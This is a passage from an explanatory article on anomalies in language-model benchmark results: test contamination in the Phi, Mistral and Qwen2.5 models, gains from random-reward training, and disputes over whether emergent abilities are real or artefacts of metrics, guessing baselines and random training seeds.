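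Zhang and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning had created the agreement artificially. They ranked the base models by how well each predicted new text before any fine-tuning, and compared that ranking with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. The average τ was 0.78, which suggests that the adjusted rankings reflect something already present in the models. For instruction-tuned models it was only 0.51, as might be expected, since instruction tuning tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The choice of benchmarks may have made the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers had excluded six on which fine-tuning gave anomalous results, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models.

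The method also needs practice data, which many recent benchmarks don't provide, and permission to fine-tune the models. Some companies restrict fine-tuning of their commercial models, so outsiders often can't use it to check whether such a model is above the trend because of practice.

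## Phi, Mistral and Qwen on familiar and fresh maths problems

Outsiders who cannot fine-tune a model can still test it on new questions. If a family scores too well for its size because its training data included the test questions, its scores should fall on questions that could not have been in that data. This check compares each model's score on the original test with its own score on the new questions, so differences in size and training compute between families matter much less.

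In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested 63 models on GSM8K and on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and paid people to write the new problems, which they kept private.

### Matching the difficulty

The comparison is misleading if the new problems are harder than the old ones. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. A second person solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers dropped the problem if the two answers differed. This check and a quality audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The researchers then removed more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

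Three checks tested whether GSM1k, the set of new problems, matches GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two old models whose training data predates GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

These checks can rule out a large difference in difficulty but not a small one. If 14 people took each test, the difference of 0.29 problems has a standard error of about 0.4. One of the old models, GPT-2, gets less than 1% right on either test, so it could not have shown a drop of several points. If the tests do differ, GSM1k is probably slightly easier, because the second solver's check would tend to remove confusing problems. The true drops would then be a little larger than the measured ones.

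### The drops in Phi and Mistral

Of the 63 models, 52 scored lower on GSM1k. The largest drop was 8 points, in Yi-6B-Chat. Zhang and colleagues found the most consistent drops in two families, Microsoft's Phi and the models of the French company Mistral AI. The table gives scores in per cent and drops in percentage points. The drops were calculated before rounding.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with another prompt |
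|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini 4k | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3 Mini 128k | 75.7 | 74.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Medium 4k | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3 Medium 128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 35.3 | 32.9 | 2.5 | −1.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
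| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.1 | 55.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 66.0 | 63.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 76.7 | 74.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Mistral Small | 79.0 | 76.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |

Most of these drops are small compared with the sampling error. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so if a model's true accuracy on both tests is p, the standard error of the gap is

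√( p(1 − p) × (1/1319 + 1/1205) )

The standard error of the gap between a model's scores on the familiar and fresh problems is 2.0 points at 50% accuracy and 1.4 points at 85%. For a model near 50%, a gap of 3 points or more in either direction would appear by chance about 13% of the time. The researchers label their p-values two-tailed, but they are one-sided, which makes the evidence look stronger. With two-sided tests at the 5% level, the drop is significant in four of the six Phi models but only one of the ten Mistral models, Mistral Medium.

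The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. The standard prompt contains five worked examples from GSM8K's training set, and the alternative uses examples from elsewhere and a different answer format. With the alternative, the average drop falls from 3.8 to 2.3 points for Phi and from 2.3 to 0.9 for Mistral. The answer format can have a large effect. One DeepSeek maths model scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with the alternative. On the new problems, it scored 3 points higher than on GSM8K with the standard prompt but 6 points lower with the alternative.

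### Does the same sign in ten models add up?

Nine of the ten Mistral models did worse on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K, but these results are not independent. All ten models answered the same two sets of questions, and some are fine-tuned versions of others. If GSM1k happened to include a few more hard problems than GSM8K, nearly every model would do worse on it. Nine or more drops would occur only about 1% of the time if each result were an independent coin toss, so that figure overstates the evidence. Similarly, the average Mistral drop of 2.3 points would have a standard error of about 0.6 if the ten errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 1.3, and the average drop is not clearly different from zero.

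Comparing families is more informative, because any difference in difficulty between the two tests affects them all. Twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini family scored an average of half a point higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Relative to them, Phi dropped by 4.3 points and Mistral by 2.8 (2.7 and 1.3 with the alternative prompt). The evidence is therefore fairly good for Phi and only suggestive for Mistral.

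Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, does unusually well for its size even on the new problems. It solved 50.4% of them, compared with 24.6% for Llama 2 13B and 54.4% for Llama 2 70B. Familiarity with the questions can account for about 6 points of its GSM8K score, but not for most of its lead over models of similar size. Training on similar problems could explain much of the rest, since it would also help with new problems of the same kind.

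*Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies the ways test material can reach a model, has a separate category for new problems that follow patterns so common in the training data that the model can skip the reasoning they are meant to test. Changing names and numbers or adding irrelevant clauses can expose this, but a matched set like GSM1k is not designed to do so.

### Mistral Large

Mistral Large is the only model in its family with no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the strongest models show little or no drop. These models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones, or their developers may have kept test questions out of the training data more carefully. The researchers favour the first explanation because Mistral AI is unlikely to have taken special care with only its largest model.

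A third possibility is that a model solves so many problems unaided that memorised answers add little to its score. If a model can solve a share *a* of new problems and has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the old ones, regardless of difficulty, its score on the old test is *a* + *m*(1 − *a*). The gap between its old and new scores is then *m*(1 − *a*). With 10% of the answers memorised, a model that solves half of the new problems has a gap of 5 points, but one that solves 85% has a gap of only 1.5. The same amount of leakage could still inflate the stronger model's score on a harder test.

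Limited room does not fully explain Mistral Large's result, because Mixtral 8x22B Instruct and Phi-3 Medium 128k scored slightly higher on GSM8K and still dropped by 2.6 and 4.4 points. The exception may just be chance. Mistral Large's gap of −0.1 has a 95% interval of roughly −2.9 to +2.7, which includes the family average. If all ten models had the same true drop of 2.3 points, the lowest of the ten estimates would probably still be close to zero.

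### Do the models with larger drops know the test questions?

If leaked questions caused the drops, the models with the largest drops should be the most likely to reproduce GSM8K's text. Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per character that each model assigned to the test set, and found that it tended to be higher in models with larger drops. The abstract gives the strength of this relationship as r² = 0.36, but the main text gives 0.36 as the rank correlation, with a p-value of 0.03. The second reading fits better with the paper's Kendall's τ of 0.29, and would mean that the two rankings share only about 13% of their variation.

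Several models don't fit the pattern. Mixtral 8x22B assigned the test set the lowest probability of any model and its Instruct version the highest, but their drops were almost the same. Math-Shepherd, a maths model built on Mistral 7B, had one of the largest drops (7.2 points) but assigned the test set a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. Llemma, a maths model with public training data, assigned the test set a high probability but had hardly any drop, although its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in that data.

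Leaked questions are therefore probably only one cause. Developers may also have collected training data that resembles the test, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. Either could raise scores on the old problems more than on the new ones, even if the training data contained no test questions.

### Random rewards that improved Qwen2.5

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models were another kind of exception, because they improved after training that should have taught them nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Normally only correct answers earn a reward, but the researchers also tried rewarding answers at random, rewarding only certain wrong answers, and rewarding any answer with its result in a box.

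They tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4%.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

The random and wrong-answer rewards did little for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models and made some of them worse. A researcher who tested a new training method only on Qwen2.5 could easily have concluded that it worked in general. The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several families and using random rewards as a control.

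Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a behaviour they call code reasoning. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 35.0% without. After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%. Starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points without any extra training, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's by 21.6 points.

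They think that random rewards strengthen such habits through clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which it can never reach because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore restrains increases in unlikely tokens more than in likely ones, and the model increasingly does what it already tended to do.

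### Evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen the problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

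AMC and AIME are American school competitions, and the last two tests appeared after Qwen2.5's release. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when shown only the first 60% of each problem. These results are strong evidence that many of the older problems were in its training data.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. They conclude that random rewards had worked on MATH-500 by helping the model retrieve memorised answers.

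The experiment supports that conclusion less directly than the completion test does. Long sums differ from competition problems in more than their novelty, and Wu and colleagues used a graded reward for how close an answer was, whereas the earlier study scored answers only as right or wrong. The AIME results of Shao and colleagues match the GSM1k design more closely. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, all the reward types except correct rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each year has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

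Part of the improvement came from starting scores that were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with Alibaba's official results and other standardised tests. Most of the papers reported much lower scores, and some trained models did worse than a properly tested model did before reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found that the base Qwen models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat format. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent learning brought it back to the level it reached without that format.

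### A competing explanation: stronger models gain more

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that either clipping or contamination is the main cause of the gains from random rewards. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without it, whereas Shao and colleagues had found no consistent improvement without clipping. Chen and colleagues also obtained gains from random rewards in a Llama 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but not in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They argue that the gains depend on how strong a model already is on the problems.

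Their mathematical argument explains stability better than improvement. If n of a model's G answers to a question are right, random rewards reduce the training signal for right answers by an average of n(G − n)/G, compared with correct rewards. With 16 answers, the reduction is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. But n(G − n)/G is also the entire signal that correct rewards would have given, so random rewards don't favour right answers on average, however strong the model is. The distilled Llama isn't a clean counterexample to the contamination explanation either, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both its base model and its teacher.

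Later results are also mixed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorisation in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took a partly trained OLMo 2 model and trained it further with random rewards, on prompts made up of an instruction to solve a maths problem followed by random tokens. Its accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The training prompts contained no maths problems, so they can't have triggered recall of particular test questions. Random rewards can evidently bring out existing abilities in models from more than one family.

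*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The evidence that Qwen2.5 memorised much of MATH-500 is far stronger than the evidence that memorisation caused the whole gain.

### Contamination tests in 2026

The completion test can mislead when little of a problem is left to complete. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tried it on seven models with 60 recent AIME problems as a control. Given the first 80% of each problem, models completed 8.6% of them, often because the only words left were a stock request such as "Find m+n". Given the first 60%, no model completed any of them exactly, so the 54.6% that Wu and colleagues found with the same share shown is hard to dismiss as guesswork.

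Anand also used other families as the baseline. He counted a problem as specific to a model only if the model closely reproduced its ending and models from other families typically did not. At a 60% threshold, 11.4% of MATH-500 problems were specific to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 5.8% to the 1.5B version, but no more than 1.6% were specific to any of the other five models. DeepSeek had fine-tuned two of those five from Qwen2.5-Math. Fine-tuning may have removed their ability to recite the problems without removing the advantage of having seen them, so passing the test is weak evidence that a model did not train on the problems.

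In a stricter test, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. It counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full with its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K this way, compared with 5.1% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base, 4.4% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base and 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

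The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. This overcorrects, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions could still earn credit. It answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. The remaining questions may differ in difficulty from the leaked ones, and some may have leaked undetected, so ERNIE's real ability is still uncertain. A matched set of new problems would measure it more directly.

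## Sudden jumps in ability: metrics, random guessing and lucky training runs

A family can depart from its own trend as well as from other families. This happens when its small and medium-sized models all score at chance level and the largest does far better. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' trend.

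### The evidence from 2022

These are some of their examples, with the model size and training compute at which each ability appeared:

| Test | Family | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13B | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
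| MMLU, 26 topics | Gopher | 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70B | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | Gopher | 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (telling word meanings apart) | PaLM | 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

In every row but the first, the model is the largest in its family, so the evidence for a jump comes from a single model at the end of the size range.

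The size at which an ability appears also differs between families. Chinchilla rose above chance on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, but the two models used the same training compute, so the difference disappears when they are compared by compute. Compute doesn't explain every case. PaLM 62B had fewer parameters and used less training compute than GPT-3 175B or Google's LaMDA 137B. It still scored above chance on 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which the two larger models did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

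Wei and colleagues also checked whether their choice of metric had created the jumps. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they measured the cross-entropy loss of the LaMDA models, which is lower when a model gives the right answer a higher probability. The loss improved with size even among models that still scored at chance level, so the small models were improving in a way the usual scores didn't show. On the three tasks where the model writes its own answer, the loss also began to improve faster at about the size where the scores jumped. They concluded that strict scoring, which gives no credit for partly correct answers, was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where answers can't be partly correct.

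### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, gave the metric a much larger role. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, then

success rate ≈ pᴸ

For an answer of 10 tokens, steady progress on single tokens looks like this:

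| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Success rate | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% | below 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% | below 0.1% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the success rate stays near zero and then climbs quickly. A short test also can't distinguish a low success rate from zero, as the last column shows. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 37% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, and it needs about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

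Gaps between model sizes make the rise look even sharper. OpenAI offered four GPT-3 models for outside testing, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so any change between those two sizes appears on the plot as one step.

GPT-3's results on 3-digit addition show how much the formula can explain. Models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of the problems right. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these figures, or 22%, 43% and 93%. Accuracy on whole answers grew by 21 points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models and by 64 points between the last two. Accuracy per digit grew by 64 points and then by 44, so its growth slowed. The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge,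 but the explanation doesn't require it to hold exactly.

They tested the argument on GPT-3 with two tasks, multiplying 2-digit numbers and adding 4-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped when the answers had four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, remove or change to correct the answer, and the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

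For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the jumps that researchers had identified by hand appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the benchmark often scores a task in several ways, and that the jumps were missing under the other metrics. Without that comparison, the 92% could simply reflect how many tasks used these two metrics.

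Researchers have also created sudden jumps on purpose. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

Selection bias may add to the problem. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues say about a million). Some of these would show a jump by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported cases of emergence seem to be products of the analysis, not that emergence never happens.

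### Objections to the new metrics

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), questions whether token edit distance measures arithmetic at all. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. The survey also points out that the plots with more test questions use a logarithmic axis for accuracy, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% can look gradual.

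The first objection is partly about what the test is for. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that a metric's relation to real mastery of a task matters as well as its mathematical form. Whole-answer accuracy is the right measure of usefulness for someone who needs correct sums, because an answer with one wrong digit is of little use to them, but forecasting the next model requires the measure that changes steadily.

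Berti and colleagues also list tasks that still show jumps under metrics with partial credit, including French-to-English translation. The translation example is weak evidence because translation tests often use BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is a sharp metric. It can be zero when a translation shares no run of four words with the reference, even if many single words match.

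Another dispute concerns the emergence score, which Schaeffer and colleagues took from the BIG-Bench researchers to search for jumps automatically. Apart from a plus or minus sign for the direction of the trend, it is

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / typical step between neighbouring sizes

where the typical step is the median, ignoring direction. Berti and colleagues say that the cut-off was 100, and argue that this is too strict. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have steps of 5, 10 and 70 points, so the emergence score is 85 / 10, or 8.5, despite the obvious jump at the end.

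The score is also sensitive to noise. In an invented family with results of 25.0, 25.1, 25.2 and 60%, the score is 350. If the second and third results were 27% and 25% instead, which could easily happen by chance, it would fall to 17.5. A high cut-off would therefore miss real jumps on short tests. This objection only slightly weakens the main argument, because Schaeffer and colleagues give no cut-off where they define the score. They also describe it as only suggestive, which is why they used the jumps identified by hand as well.

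### Thresholds in training loss and the level of random guessing

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pre-training loss instead of size. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks at repeated points during training. They also trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of text.

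Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight tasks, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese tests, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise.

For the two multiple-choice tests in this second group, Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics as well. The probability that the model gave to the right option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to remove jumps in LaMDA, improved before the threshold too, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement wasn't learning. For one question, the Brier score is

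Σ (1 if the option is right, otherwise 0, − the probability the model gives it)²

summed over the options, and lower is better. A model that always gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. A model that is always certain of option A scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it isn't, which averages 1.5. Neither uses the question at all. A family that moves from 1.5 to 0.75 as it grows has learned only to be less confident in its guesses, so the baseline for real ability is 0.75.

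The same problem affects the cross-entropy check by Wei and colleagues. On their three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right ones, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. With two options, a model that puts 99% on one of them regardless of the question has an average loss of 2.3, while a model that always puts 50% on each has a loss of 0.69, even though it is no better at picking the right answer.

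Du and colleagues then calculate guessing baselines for the four LaMDA tasks. The tasks have two, two, four and five options, and the baselines are 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. Only the largest LaMDA model scores above them. Du and colleagues assume that the published scores were averaged over the options, which they inferred from how low the scores were. But for the two tasks with two options, 0.25 also follows from Schaeffer and colleagues' simplified formula. A smooth curve under a continuous metric is therefore weak evidence of gradual learning unless the plot shows the guessing level.

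These results support a threshold but not a sudden jump, because scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. The value of 2.2 is specific to these models, since loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer divides it. Du and colleagues found that loss predicted performance in Meta's first Llama models too, but only on question-answering and commonsense tasks, so this finding doesn't test the threshold on MMLU or GSM8K. Part of the MMLU threshold may come from the multiple-choice format, because practice with the format lets much smaller models score above chance.

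### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Nearly all of these plots show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models at each size, varying only the random seed. On some tasks the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned the skill and those that had not, with few in between.

An invented example shows what this does to a scaling trend. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one scores 0%, and the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes:

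| Size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | One run per size, family A | One run per size, family B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% |

The average score rises by 18 points at every step. But a developer who trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, as in family A, and it could come at any of the four steps. In most of the remaining cases, the score drops at some step, as in family B. If the developer trains only the three middle sizes, there is a 9% chance that the smallest model succeeds and the largest fails, which reverses the slope even though nothing in the training recipe is unusual. Using the same seed at every size doesn't help, because the starting values it produces for a small model have no meaningful relation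 to those for a large one.

Zhao and colleagues first trained small models from scratch to count or add, and tested them on longer sequences than those in training. For addition, they trained 200 models per size on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs both mostly rose gradually. For counting, they trained 250 models per size, and one random seed gave a nearly straight trend while another gave a sudden jump.

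Some of the change was abrupt. Models with fewer than three layers never learned to add longer numbers, and the first successful runs appeared at three layers. The skill seems to require a minimum model size, but that minimum can be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

On the counting task, wider models also did worse on average within a certain range of sizes. The successful runs kept improving throughout that range, but fewer runs succeeded. Average performance can therefore fall even while the successful runs steadily improve.

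Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained 80 copies of the 0.5B model on news text mixed with MMLU-style questions:

| Share of MMLU-style questions in training | Results of the 0.5B model on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | most runs near 0% |
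| 10% | two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above |
| more than 20% | all runs around 25% or above |

Guessing gives 25%, so a score near 0% means the model failed to produce valid answers. The clusters mainly separate runs that relearned the answer format from runs that didn't, and are a weaker measure of subject knowledge. In the 10% mixture, all runs of the 1.5B model scored around chance or above. Comparing it with the 0.5B model doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the 1.5B model went through its training data five times and the 0.5B model only twice.

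The clusters also appeared under a continuous measure of loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001), so strict scoring can't be the whole explanation. But the loss on ordinary training text formed one smooth cluster, so a developer could not use it to tell which runs had failed.

In a third experiment, small models learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one, but only the second is correct English. With three layers, most of the 80 runs scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, while with six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied one rule consistently, but the random seed influenced which one.

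The evidence for two clusters comes from small models or models with partly erased weights. Nobody has trained enough copies of a 175B model to know whether GPT-3's jumps were due to luck. Still, these experiments show that a single run per size is a poor basis for identifying the exact size at which an ability appears.

### Jumps within one training run

Results can also depend on when a developer stops training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved checkpoints of OLMo 3 on questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one test, the example sums in the prompt have the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the model must work out 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4.

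OLMo 3 32B answered 81% of such questions correctly after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. A plot of accuracy against model size would show a complete failure for the 32B model if it used the middle checkpoint.

Wen and colleagues treated three ordinary explanations as null hypotheses:

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the testing | Ran the same checkpoints on 10 common datasets | Scores were stable |
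| Choice of metric | Replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one | The jumps remained |
| Ordinary fluctuation in training | Trained a checkpoint for one more step, and averaged five neighbouring checkpoints | One step changed almost nothing, and averaging reduced the jumps without removing them |

The first result makes a fault in the testing software unlikely. The second is less conclusive, because a difference in probabilities can also exaggerate a change. When the two answers share nearly all the probability, the difference moves from +0.9 to −0.9 as the odds go from about 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer to 20 to 1 against. Further changes in the odds barely affect the difference, so a steady drift in the odds would look like a switch between two levels. Plotting the logarithm of the odds would avoid this.

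Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a problem compete for limited capacity in the model, and that the most recent training data influences which one the model uses. Larger models switched less than smaller ones on easy tasks but behaved like them on harder tasks. The questions were designed to tempt the model, and scores on common datasets stayed stable, so the result is a reason for caution mainly with tests that have an attractive wrong answer.

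### How common irregular trends are

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study, which had predicted scores from a model's loss on held-out text. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28 (61%), they got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or jumped. Only the jumps resemble emergence, so the 61% doesn't measure how often abilities emerge.

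Whether a task follows a scaling trend also depends on the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that appeared in two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models tested there covered too narrow a range of loss. A departure from the trend on a single task is therefore less surprising than the smooth curves for training loss suggest, and the same task may follow a trend in another laboratory's experiments.

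Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang that found no sharp jump on any of the 12 benchmarks in two sets of public leaderboard results, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. But pooling model families can hide jumps. If each family improves suddenly at a different size, the average over all of them still rises gradually.

Poor tuning of small models can also distort a trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random training settings, such as learning rates, at several model sizes. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries only a few settings is therefore more likely to tune a small model badly than a large one, which can exaggerate the benefit of size. They also conclude from earlier work that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular trends on tests but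 don't eliminate them.

### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Some of the dispute is about what the word means:

| Source | An ability is emergent if |
|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and the smaller ones gave no way to predict it |
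| Schaeffer and colleagues | the model's outputs change sharply and unpredictably with size |
| Du and colleagues | models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and those with a lower loss have it |
| Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, as described by Berti and colleagues | the model has formed a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour |

Suppose six models of increasing size score 25, 25, 25, 30, 35 and 40% on a four-option test. The first definition would probably count this as emergence, because the rise can't be predicted from the three smallest models' scores. The second would not, because nothing changes sharply. The fourth can't be applied without looking inside the models. People who agree on the scores could therefore disagree about whether to call this emergence. The threshold that Du and colleagues found follows a similar pattern, so it contradicts the case against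 sudden jumps less than it first appears to.

Other disagreements are factual, and further experiments could settle them. One is whether the smaller LaMDA models did better than guessing on the tasks where a continuous metric seemed to remove the jump. Another is whether large models would also fall into two clusters if someone trained enough of them.

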